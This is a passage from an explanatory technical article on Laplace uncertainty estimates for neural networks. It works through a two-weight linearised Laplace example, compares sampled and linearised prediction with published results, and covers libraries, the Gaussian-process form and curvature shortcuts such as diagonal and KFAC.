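# Laplace uncertainty estimates for deep neural networks: how reliable they are, and whether variational methods improve them

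## Why trained networks need error bars, and how error bars are scored

A Laplace uncertainty estimate is a set of error bars for the predictions of an already trained neural network. It is computed from the curvature of the training loss around the network's final weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The error bars are narrow when a prediction depends on weights that cannot change much without worsening the fit to the training data, and wide when it depends on weights that can. The method belongs to Bayesian deep learning, which works with a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. The main alternative in that field is variational inference, which finds such a distribution by optimisation.

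Classifiers show most clearly why networks need error bars. A classifier's last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores (logits) into positive numbers that add up to one, and users read those numbers as probabilities. Softmax does this whether or not the input resembles the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits will spread its probability over the ten digits even for a photograph of a boot, and it may put 99% on one of them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The network had error bars from Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary. Even so, some clothing got very low uncertainty, and some genuine digits got high uncertainty.

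One widely used remedy is to include stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs in training and penalise confident answers on them. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) notes that developers usually pick these stand-ins by rule of thumb. The inputs that arrive later may look nothing like them. A Bayesian method needs no stand-ins because it is meant to determine from the training data alone which predictions those data support.

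To do that, it has to separate two sources of uncertainty. Uncertainty from noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) remains no matter how many examples of the same kind we collect. For example, a photograph taken in poor light has random errors in its pixels, and two careful people may label the same ambiguous image differently. Uncertainty from lack of data (epistemic uncertainty) shrinks as we collect more relevant examples. The boot is a problem of lack of data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the boundary between the two kinds depends on the model as well as on the world. House prices appear noisy when a model uses only floor area, but much of that noise disappears when it also uses the address.

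### From one set of weights to a distribution

Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathcal D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal D)}.$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observed data under a network with weights $\theta$. The posterior $p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$ is the distribution over weights after seeing the data. The denominator is a constant that makes the posterior integrate to one.

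*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains that ordinary training already does half of this calculation. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Weight decay, the common penalty $\|\theta\|^2/2\gamma^2$ on large weights, is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\gamma^2$. Minimising their sum therefore finds the most probable weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. If $\mathcal L(\theta)$ is the full training loss, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal L(\theta)}$ everywhere, so evaluating the loss gives the posterior up to a normalising constant. That constant is an integral over every weight in the network, often millions of them, and nobody can compute it exactly.

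With the posterior in hand, one would predict by averaging over it:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\left[p(y\mid x,\theta)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ stands for an average, here over all weight settings, with each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose two settings fit the training data equally well, but on a new image the first gives "cat" a probability of 99% and the second gives it 31%. Their average is 65%, much less confident than the first setting's prediction alone.

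The separate predictions can also show where the uncertainty comes from. If both settings give 50% on one image, but one gives 99% and the other 1% on a second image, the average is 50% for both images. The predictions agree on the first image, which suggests that the uncertainty comes from noise. They differ widely on the second, which suggests a lack of data. A standard measure of this disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is zero for the first image and about 0.64 for the second, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69.

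### Two ways to choose a Gaussian

The exact posterior is intractable, so practical methods replace it with something simpler. *Position* (2026), which argues for sampling methods instead, describes the two common shortcuts. One is to optimise a simpler surrogate distribution. The other is to assume that training has found the MAP estimate and approximate the posterior locally around it.

The local route is the Laplace approximation. At the MAP estimate the slope of the loss is zero, so near that point the loss looks like a bowl whose shape depends on its second derivatives. Replacing the loss by this bowl turns $e^{-\mathcal L}$ into a Gaussian:

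$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\approx\mathcal N\!\left(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\,\Sigma\right),\qquad \Sigma=\left(\nabla^2_\theta\,\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{MAP}})\right)^{-1}.$$

The matrix of second derivatives is called the Hessian, and its inverse is the covariance. For a single weight with a curvature of 100, the variance is 1/100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If the curvature is 4, the standard deviation is 0.5. Error bars are therefore wider in directions with lower curvature.

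Pierre-Simon de Laplace introduced the underlying method in 1774, according to *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). Its use for neural networks goes back to the physicist David MacKay, who first presented his framework in a short conference paper, *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991). The standard reference is his longer paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), which derives error bars on both the weights and the outputs of a network. The method still appeals in practice because it leaves training unchanged and adds work only afterwards, so it applies even to a network that someone else trained and put online. Modern versions modify the formula by substituting a better-behaved curvature matrix for the Hessian, and they usually linearise the network when they predict.

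Variational inference takes the other route. The user picks a family of distributions $q(\theta)$, for instance all Gaussians, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q(\theta)-\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$ over weights drawn from $q$; it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The unknown constant of the posterior would get in the way, but it does not depend on $q$ and drops out of the search. What is left to maximise is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, here in the form that Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, give:

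$$\text{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb E_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\right]-\text{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right).$$

The first term favors distributions whose weights fit the data. The second penalizes moving away from the prior, which keeps $q$ from shrinking to a point. In large networks the family is often "mean-field", meaning that each weight has its own mean and variance and the weights are uncorrelated.

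Laplace and variational methods can both produce a Gaussian, but the two Gaussians can differ considerably. Laplace takes its covariance from the curvature at a single point. The variational solution depends on the loss over the whole region that the Gaussian covers, and at the optimum its inverse covariance equals the average curvature over that region. Consider a toy case with one weight and the loss $\theta^2/2+\theta^4/4$, whose curvature increases away from the minimum at zero. The curvature at zero is 1, so Laplace gives a variance of 1. The best variational Gaussian has a variance of 0.43, and numerical integration of the exact posterior gives 0.47. Laplace overestimates the variance because it ignores the higher curvature away from the minimum. If the curvature decreased away from the minimum instead, Laplace's error bars would be too narrow. On an exactly quadratic loss the two methods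 agree, provided the variational family includes every Gaussian.

### Scoring the result

Four scores recur in the literature on these methods.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood (NLL), lower is better | Average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true answer | $p=0.9$ costs 0.11; $p=0.01$ costs 4.61 |
| Brier score, lower is better | Squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest | Prediction (0.8, 0.2), first class true: $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$ |
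| Expected calibration error (ECE), lower is better | Average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting predictions into bins by confidence | 100 predictions at 90% confidence, 80 of them right: a gap of 0.10 |
| OOD AUROC, higher is better | Chance that a random unfamiliar ("out-of-distribution") input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one | Familiar scores 0.1 and 0.4, unfamiliar 0.3 and 0.6: 3 of the 4 pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |

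NLL and the Brier score are "proper" scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, because it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. It also works for regression, where the model predicts a number with an error bar. If the prediction is 10 and the truth is 13, a Gaussian error bar with standard deviation 1 gives an NLL of 5.4, one of 3 gives 2.5, and one of 9 gives 3.2. Error bars that are too wide also raise the NLL, but more slowly than ones that are too narrow.

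ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A classifier that answers 50% for every input in a balanced two-class problem is right half the time, so its ECE is zero even though it does not distinguish the classes. Gillis and Trappenberg also note that ECE depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins. A low ECE therefore means little unless accuracy or NLL is reported with it.

A more serious limitation for the boot problem is that ECE is usually computed on test data of the same kind as the training data. For example, a digit classifier might be tested on 1,000 digits, with 98% confidence on 900 of them and 60% on the other 100. If it gets 882 of the 900 and 60 of the 100 right, its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its ECE is zero. The same classifier might then be given 1,000 pictures of clothing and have 99% confidence on 700 and 50% on 300. If the uncertainty score is one minus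 confidence, the 700 rank below every digit and the 300 rank above every digit. The OOD AUROC is then 0.30, worse than the 0.50 expected from random guessing. The ECE is still zero because it was calculated without the clothing pictures.

Temperature scaling, the standard low-compute way to recalibrate a network, divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data. In a two-class problem, this doesn't change the order of the confidences, so an AUROC computed from them stays the same even if the ECE improves. More generally, Gillis and Trappenberg point out that calibration after training corrects the scale of confidence on familiar data but adds no information about unfamiliar inputs.

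AUROC depends only on how the error bars are ranked, so a regression model whose error bars are all ten times too small can still score a perfect 1.0. Anyone who uses the size of an error bar, for example to set a safety margin, also needs NLL or a calibration check.

### Fidelity and usefulness

None of these scores measures fidelity, which is how closely an approximation matches the true posterior. Higher fidelity often does not make the error bars more useful.

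The best-known evidence is the cold posterior effect, in which predictions often improve when researchers sharpen the posterior by raising it to the power $1/T$, with a "temperature" $T$ below 1, although Bayes' rule corresponds to $T=1$. Cheng and colleagues tested several approximate methods on three image datasets, with four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which earlier researchers had suspected of causing the effect. Mean-field variational methods still showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while the results for Laplace varied. If the prior and likelihood were right and the inference exact, $T=1$ should be the appropriate choice, so at least one of those conditions fails in practice. Where the prior or likelihood is wrong, more exact inference will not correct it.

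Gillis and Trappenberg's comparison of whole families of methods supports the same conclusion. They describe Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long series of samples from the posterior, as more faithful than variational inference, yet they give both the same middling ratings for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They give the top ratings to deep ensembles, which train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions, although ensembles have a much weaker claim to being Bayesian. The ratings are three-level judgements pooled from studies with different networks and datasets, so they are too coarse to measure the gap. They report a plausible explanation, which is that separately trained networks settle in different valleys of the loss, while a Gaussian around one solution, whether Laplace or variational, covers only one valley.

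Measuring fidelity also requires stating what the method is meant to approximate. Some variational methods approximate the posterior itself. Others approximate the Gaussian that a Laplace approximation would have produced, because even that takes a lot of computation for a large network. Such a method can match the Gaussian to three decimal places and still reproduce all of its errors. To test fidelity, we have to compute the target exactly on a small enough problem. Testing usefulness requires held-out labels and unfamiliar inputs, and a good result on images of clothing does not guarantee one on blurred digits.

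## Fitting a linearised Laplace approximation step by step

A linearised Laplace approximation gives an error bar for each of a trained network's predictions. It replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights, which makes each output linear in the weights, though it can still be nonlinear in the input. For a network with only two weights, we can do every step by hand and compare the result with the exact posterior.

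The example network is $f(x)=v\max(0,wx)$, where $v$ and $w$ are the weights. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If $w$ is positive, the output is $vwx$ for positive $x$ and zero for negative $x$. The training data are the points (1, 2.2) and (2, 4.4), the noise variance is 1, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

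### From trained weights to an output variance

The first step is ordinary training, which here means minimising

$$\mathcal L(v,w)=\tfrac12(2.2-vw)^2+\tfrac12(4.4-2vw)^2+\tfrac12(v^2+w^2).$$

The MAP estimate is $v=w=\sqrt2$, which gives a slope of 2. A slope of 2.2 would fit both points exactly, but the prior favours smaller weights.

The weights of a downloaded network are rarely an exact MAP estimate. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) uses them as one, and notes that this is an approximation unless training used weight decay that matches the prior. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) gives the conversion. With $N$ training examples, a prior precision of $\delta$ (one divided by the prior variance) corresponds to weight decay of $\delta/N$. For example, weight decay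 of 0.0005 on 50,000 images implies a precision of 25 and a prior variance of 0.04.

The second step is to compute the Jacobian $J(x)$, which has one row for each output and one column for each weight. For positive $x$, the example gives

$$J(x)=\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial v},\ \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right]=[wx,\ vx]=[\sqrt2\,x,\ \sqrt2\,x].$$

Automatic differentiation, the standard way software computes derivatives, needs one backward pass through the network per output, as Antorán Cabiscol (2024) explains in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*. A classifier with 1,000 classes therefore needs 1,000 passes for each image.

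The third step adds up the curvature from all training examples and the precision of the prior. With prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, the result is

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}J(x_n)^\top\Lambda_n J(x_n)+\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I.$$

The sum is the generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix. $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. In regression it is one divided by the noise variance. In a two-class problem it is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This equals 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so a training image with $p$ near 0 or 1 adds much less curvature than one with $p$ near 0.5, if their Jacobians are similar.

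In the example, the two points contribute $2\cdot 1^2+2\cdot 2^2=10$ to every entry of the matrix. The fourth step is to invert the total:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}11&10\\10&11\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1{21}\begin{bmatrix}11&-10\\-10&11\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each weight has a variance of 0.52, and the correlation between them is −0.91. The data determine the slope fairly well but provide little information about how it divides between $v$ and $w$.

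The fifth step converts uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about outputs. The epistemic variance, the part due to lack of data, is

$$J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top=\frac{4x^2}{21}\quad\text{for } x>0.$$

It is 0.19 at $x=1$, next to the data, and 19 at $x=10$. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.44 and 4.4.

For negative $x$ the variance is zero, even though there are no training data there. The output on that side is zero for every positive $w$, so the Jacobian is also zero. The exact posterior gives almost the same variance, because the probability that $w$ is negative is less than 0.02%. The false certainty comes from the choice of network and prior, so a better approximation would not remove it.

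ReLUs cause a further problem in networks that add a constant, or bias, before applying the ReLU. The Jacobian jumps where a unit switches on, so the error bar jumps too. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, saw these jumps in a one-dimensional test and used the smooth tanh function for their other experiments with Laplace.

### From an output variance to a prediction

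Regression needs only one more addition. The prediction is a Gaussian whose mean is the trained network's output and whose variance is the epistemic variance plus the noise variance:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\mathcal N\!\left(f(x),\ J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top+\sigma^2\right).$$

At $x=10$ in the example, the mean is 20 and the variance is about 20, so the standard deviation is 4.5.

In classification, the Gaussian describes the logits. To get class probabilities, we average the softmax over this Gaussian, but that integral has no closed form. Daxberger and colleagues review several approximations. The simplest is to draw many sets of logits, apply the softmax to each and average the results. This requires little computation once we have the Gaussian, because each draw contains one number per class instead of one per weight.

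For two classes there is also a formula called the probit approximation. It replaces the logistic curve with a similar curve that we can average over a Gaussian exactly. If the logit has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, then

$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}.$$

A logit of 4 gives a probability of 98.2% with no uncertainty, 96.7% with a variance of 1, and 77% with a variance of 25. Uncertainty pulls the probability towards 50% but never past it, so the predicted class stays the same.

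With more than two classes, the extended probit approximation divides each logit by its own factor before applying the softmax. This can change the predicted class, even though linearised Laplace preserves the network's mean logits. For example, if two logits are 3.0 and 2.5 and their variances are 10 and 0, the corrected logits are 1.35 and 2.5. The Laplace bridge, another option that Daxberger and colleagues describe, converts the Gaussian into a distribution over the class probabilities, which also shows how uncertain each probability is.

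### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian

The original Laplace approximation uses the Hessian of the loss. By the chain rule, the loss $\ell$ on one training example has the Hessian

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell=J^\top\Lambda J+\sum_c\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_c}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_c,$$

where $c$ runs over the network's outputs. The GGN keeps $J^\top\Lambda J$ and drops the sum. The sum multiplies the slope of the loss at each output by the second derivatives of the network. In regression that slope is the residual, the prediction minus the target, divided by the noise variance.

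At the MAP estimate of the two-weight network, the residuals are −0.2 and −0.4. They lower the off-diagonal entries by 1, so the exact Hessian is $\begin{bmatrix}11&9\\9&11\end{bmatrix}$. With this Hessian, the linearised formula would give an epistemic variance of $0.20x^2$ instead of $0.19x^2$. Saiapin and Batselier (2026), in *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines*, derive the Hessian for a larger family of models that multiply groups of weights together. In those models, the residuals also appear only in the parts of the Hessian that couple different groups.

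The terms that the GGN drops can cause much bigger problems away from a minimum. Suppose training stops early, at $v=w=0.5$. The loss still curves downwards in the direction that increases both weights, and the Hessian has an eigenvalue (the curvature along one of its principal directions) of −6.25. Inverting the Hessian would give a negative variance. At the same point, the GGN plus the prior precision has eigenvalues of 3.5 and 1. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, point out that with a strictly convex regulariser such as weight decay, the linearised approach gives a valid covariance at any weights. This matters because training a large network rarely reaches an exact minimum.

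A valid covariance is convenient, but it does not by itself justify dropping part of the Hessian. Immer and colleagues note two conditions under which nothing is lost. One is that every residual is zero, which is unrealistic for noisy data and would usually indicate overfitting. The other is that the network is linear in its weights, so that its second derivatives vanish. We can make this second condition true by replacing the network with

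$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)=f(x,\theta^*)+J(x)(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*$ are the trained weights. The GGN is the exact Hessian of the data loss for this linear model. Immer and colleagues conclude that the resulting Gaussian describes the weights of the linear model, and that we should therefore predict with the linear model as well.

According to Antorán Cabiscol, MacKay had already used both the GGN and linearised predictions in the early 1990s, but as separate approximations. Antorán Cabiscol derives the method in the opposite order, linearising the network first. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the linear model's posterior is exactly Gaussian, so no Laplace approximation is needed. Classification still needs one because cross-entropy is not quadratic in the logits.

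We can check this on the example. In the linear model the slope is $\sqrt2(v+w)-2$. Under the prior it has a mean of −2 and a variance of 4, which is a strange prior that nobody would choose directly. The data favour a slope of 2.2 with a precision of 5. Combining the two gives

$$\text{mean}=\frac{-2/4+5\times2.2}{1/4+5}=2,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1/4+5}=\frac{4}{21}.$$

These are the trained network's slope and the variance from the earlier calculation.

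The means agree only because training reached the MAP estimate. If it had stopped at $v=w=1.3$, the network's slope would be 1.69, while the best slope in the linear model around that point would be 1.98. Standard linearised Laplace would still use the network's output as the predictive mean. Immer and colleagues also tried "refinement", which continues training in the linear model, where the loss is convex. This improved some results on small problems, but it needs the Jacobians of all training examples at every update.

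### Why sampling the weights underfits

Sampled Laplace draws weights from the same Gaussian as linearised Laplace, runs the original network with each draw and averages the outputs. Its predictions often fit even the training data poorly.

In the example, the average slope over many draws is

$$\mathbb E[vw]=\mathbb E[v]\,\mathbb E[w]+\text{Cov}(v,w)=2-\frac{10}{21}\approx1.52,$$

if we ignore the few draws, under 3%, in which $w$ is negative. At $x=2$ the average prediction is about 3.0, although the observed value is 4.4 and the trained network predicts 4.

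The error comes from the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other. To first order, moving in this direction leaves the slope unchanged, so the data do not constrain the movement and the Gaussian keeps the full prior variance of 1 there. In the real network, a step of one standard deviation either way reduces the slope from 2 to 1.5. One such step gives $v=2.12$ and $w=0.71$, for example. The weight pairs with a slope of exactly 2 lie on the curve $vw=2$, but the Gaussian stretches along a tangent to this curve.

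The exact posterior shows which prediction method is closer:

| Method | Mean slope | Standard deviation of slope |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, by numerical integration | 1.95 | 0.45 |
| Linearised Laplace | 2.00 | 0.44 |
| Sampled Laplace with the GGN | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Sampled Laplace with the exact Hessian | 1.78 | 0.57 |

Linearised Laplace estimates both the slope and its uncertainty nearly correctly, while sampled Laplace with the GGN underestimates the slope and gives it a standard deviation almost twice as large as it should be.

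Researchers give two explanations for why linearisation helps. Immer and colleagues attribute the underfitting of sampled Laplace to fitting a Gaussian for the linear model but predicting with the original network. Foong and colleagues suggest that linearisation compensates for a poor Gaussian approximation. Both explanations apply here. Switching from the GGN to the exact Hessian, which belongs to the original network, removes about half the shortfall in the slope. The rest remains because a Gaussian cannot follow the curve. Miani's 2026 thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, similarly describes a mismatch between the Gaussian's shape and the weight changes that leave the function unchanged, and proposes a geometric correction.

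A Gaussian can also put probability on weights that the data practically rule out. Immer and colleagues trained a two-parameter classifier on points that switch from class 0 to class 1 as the input increases. A long Markov chain Monte Carlo run, their reference for the true posterior, found only positive slopes. The Laplace Gaussian extended to negative slopes because it is symmetric, and draws from there predicted the classes in reverse order. With the linear model, the same draws gave more sensible predictions.

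### The evidence from experiments

Neil Lawrence described the problem in a 2001 Cambridge thesis. Antorán Cabiscol reports that Lawrence's predictions without linearisation did not give high probability density even to the training targets.

Foong and colleagues compared linearised and sampled Laplace on nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets. With one hidden layer, linearised Laplace had the lower NLL on all nine, although on one the difference was only 0.01. On a yacht dataset, the NLL was 1.01 for linearised Laplace and 3.75 for sampled Laplace. In a harder test, they left the middle third of the data along one input out of training and tested on it. On a naval engine dataset, the NLL was then −2.20 for sampled Laplace and 15.66 for linearised Laplace. (NLL can be negative in regression because probability densities can exceed one.)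 The wider error bars of sampled Laplace probably covered errors for which those of linearised Laplace were too narrow.

Immer and colleagues extended the comparison to image classification in 2020. They used small convolutional networks that are far less accurate than current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the methods all used the same trained network. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The last column shows how well uncertainty separates these photographs from pictures of house numbers.

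| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 80.92% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Sampled Laplace | 21.74% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Sampled Laplace with damping | 80.78% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearised Laplace | 81.37% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| Gaussian process form, 3,200 training images | 81.01% | 0.555 | 0.017 | 0.820 |

Sampling from the Gaussian reduced the network's accuracy from 81% to 22%, when random guessing would give 10%. Linearised prediction from the same Gaussian restored the accuracy and gave the best detection of unfamiliar images, but its calibration error was worse than that of the network alone.

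A poor choice of prior variance does not explain the gap. Immer and colleagues tuned the prior separately for each method, and in a separate test linearised prediction performed better at every prior precision they tried. Damping prevents most of the loss of accuracy by adding terms to the precision matrix, which shrinks the Gaussian. Ritter, Botev and Barber used damping in an influential 2018 paper on sampled Laplace, and Immer and colleagues argue that this is why that paper did not show severe underfitting. However, the added terms do not come from the prior or the data, so the damped Gaussian no longer represents the stated model.

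Sampled Laplace can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones well even when it predicts badly, so underfitting can go unnoticed if only AUROC is measured. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, it cut accuracy from the trained network's 91.4% to 84.4%, but raised AUROC against handwritten digits from 0.864 to 0.945. Linearised Laplace reached an AUROC of 0.955 without the loss of accuracy.

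Linearised Laplace can outperform sampled Laplace without improving on the trained network. Immer and colleagues found that linearised Laplace had a lower NLL than sampled Laplace on each of eight small UCI classification datasets, but beat the trained network on only three. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the NLL was 0.094 for the trained network, 0.250 for linearised Laplace and 0.875 for sampled Laplace. Refinement reduced the linearised NLL to 0.150.

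More recent results also favour linearisation, with exceptions. Weber and colleagues fitted a small network to a noisy sine wave and compared the two methods under 16 combinations of curvature approximation and tuning. Linearised prediction had the lower NLL in 14 of them, and the other two both used a diagonal curvature matrix, which ignores all correlations between weights. Some applied researchers still sample. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), which predicts the energies of atoms and the forces between them, draws weights from a Laplace Gaussian with a diagonal GGN.

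### Software

Two open-source libraries carry out these steps. Daxberger and colleagues wrote `laplace` for PyTorch. The user passes in a trained model and chooses which weights to treat as uncertain and how to approximate the curvature. The library then fits the curvature on the training data, tunes the prior precision and returns predictions. The setting `pred_type="glm"` selects linearised prediction, and `link_approx="probit"` selects the probit correction for classification.

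By default, the library treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The network's outputs are linear in those weights, so linearisation is exact and the underfitting described above does not occur. However, the error bars leave out uncertainty about all earlier layers. The project's page, *aleximmer/Laplace*, warns that users "should not expect Laplace to work automatically" and advises them to experiment with the curvature, tuning and prediction options.

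`laplax`, by Weber and colleagues, is a similar library for JAX, another framework. It multiplies the curvature matrix by vectors without storing the matrix itself. It also keeps the curvature separate from the prior, which lets users try a new prior precision without recomputing the curvature. It offers both linearised and sampled prediction, so users can easily check for underfitting. When the paper appeared in 2025, the library did not yet have its own version of KFAC, a common layer-by-layer approximation of the GGN.

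### The same error bars as a Gaussian process

Inverting a matrix with one row per weight is possible for two weights but not for millions. An equivalent calculation treats the linear model as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and uses a matrix with one row per training point instead.

A Gaussian process needs a covariance function, or kernel, which gives the prior covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. In the linear model, outputs vary only because the weights vary. If each weight has prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, the kernel is therefore

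$$\kappa(x,x')=\sigma_0^2\,J(x)J(x')^\top.$$

Two inputs have a high covariance if changing the weights moves their outputs together. This covariance function is a scaled version of the neural tangent kernel, which researchers use to study how networks train. They usually compute the kernel at the random starting weights, but linearised Laplace computes it at the trained weights.

The posterior covariance of the outputs is $J(x)\Sigma J(x')^\top$, and $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the GGN plus the prior precision. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* rewrites that inverse with the Woodbury identity, a standard rule for inverting a sum of matrices. Let $\mathbf J$ contain the Jacobians of all training points and let $\Lambda$ be the block-diagonal matrix of their loss curvatures. Then

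$$\Sigma=\sigma_0^2 I-\sigma_0^2\mathbf J^\top\left(\Lambda^{-1}+\sigma_0^2\mathbf J\mathbf J^\top\right)^{-1}\mathbf J\,\sigma_0^2.$$

Multiplying by $J(x)$ on the left and $J(x')^\top$ on the right turns every product of Jacobians into a kernel:

$$K(x,x')=\kappa(x,x')-\kappa(x,X)\,Q^{-1}\kappa(X,x'),\qquad Q=\Lambda^{-1}+\kappa(X,X),$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs. The formula starts with the prior covariance and subtracts what the training data explain. Far from the data, in the sense that the kernel between $x$ and every training input is near zero, nothing is subtracted and the error bar keeps its prior width.

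In the example, $\kappa(x,x')=4xx'$ for positive inputs. The training inputs 1 and 2 give

$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}4&8\\8&16\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}5&8\\8&17\end{bmatrix}.$$

Subtracting $80x^2/21$ from the prior variance $4x^2$ at $x$ leaves $4x^2/21$, as before. The error bar grows with $x$ here because the kernel does. All positive inputs are perfectly correlated under this kernel, so the data reduce the variance by the same proportion everywhere.

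Linearised Laplace uses the data twice, first to train the network that defines the kernel and then to compute the posterior, whereas an ordinary Gaussian process fixes the form of its kernel before seeing the data. Antorán Cabiscol finds it surprising that this reuse does not make the error bars too narrow. He tentatively suggests that, because ordinary training does not choose the weights to maximise the linear model's own fit, the Jacobians do not adapt too closely to the training targets.

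The choice between the two forms depends on the sizes of the network and the dataset. With $P$ weights, inverting the weight-space matrix takes on the order of $P^3$ operations. With $N$ training points and one output, the Gaussian process form takes about $N^3$ operations for the inversion and $N^2P$ for the kernel. A network with a million weights and 1,000 training points would need about $10^{18}$ operations in weight space, but only about $10^9$ for the inversion and $10^{12}$ for the kernel in the Gaussian process form.

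For a classifier with $C$ classes, the kernel matrix has $NC$ rows. Neither form is practical for large problems. Antorán Cabiscol works with ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, on the ImageNet dataset, which has 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes. At four bytes per number, the full weight-space matrix would take up 2.5 petabytes and the kernel matrix 5.8 exabytes. Even the Jacobian for a single image would take up 100 gigabytes.

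## Making the curvature affordable and what each shortcut distorts

For a network with a million weights, the curvature matrix has a million rows and columns. At four bytes per number, it takes 4 terabytes, the combined memory of 50 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. The matrix is symmetric, so we could store only half of it, but that still takes 2 terabytes. A network ten times larger needs 100 times the memory.

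Practical methods therefore store a smaller approximation of the curvature matrix. In the two-weight network, full linearised Laplace gives an epistemic variance of $0.190x^2$ for positive inputs, and we can compare several of these shortcuts with that value to see how they change the error bar.

### Dropping correlations: diagonal and KFAC

The diagonal shortcut keeps the curvature of each weight and sets all other entries of the matrix to zero. It stores one number per weight, or 4 megabytes for a million weights, and inverting the matrix only requires taking reciprocals.

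In the example, the precision matrix has 11s on the diagonal and 10s elsewhere. Without the 10s, each weight has a variance of 1/11, and the output variance is

$$\frac{2x^2}{11}+\frac{2x^2}{11}=\frac{4x^2}{11}\approx0.364x^2.$$

This is 91% too high, the net result of two opposite errors. For each weight, the diagonal shortcut treats the other weight as known, which lowers the variance from 0.52 to 0.09. It also removes the correlation of −0.91, which made changes in $v$ and $w$ largely cancel in the output. The second error is larger here. For an output that depended on $v-w$, the full Gaussian would give a variance of 2 and the diagonal one only 0.18. The same shortcut can therefore make some error bars too wide and others too narrow.

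Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) keeps some of the correlations between weights. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) describes its two steps. The first drops every entry that links weights in different layers, which leaves one block per layer. The second approximates each block by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has a trillion entries and takes up 4 terabytes. The two factors have a million entries each and take up 8 megabytes together, and we can invert them separately.

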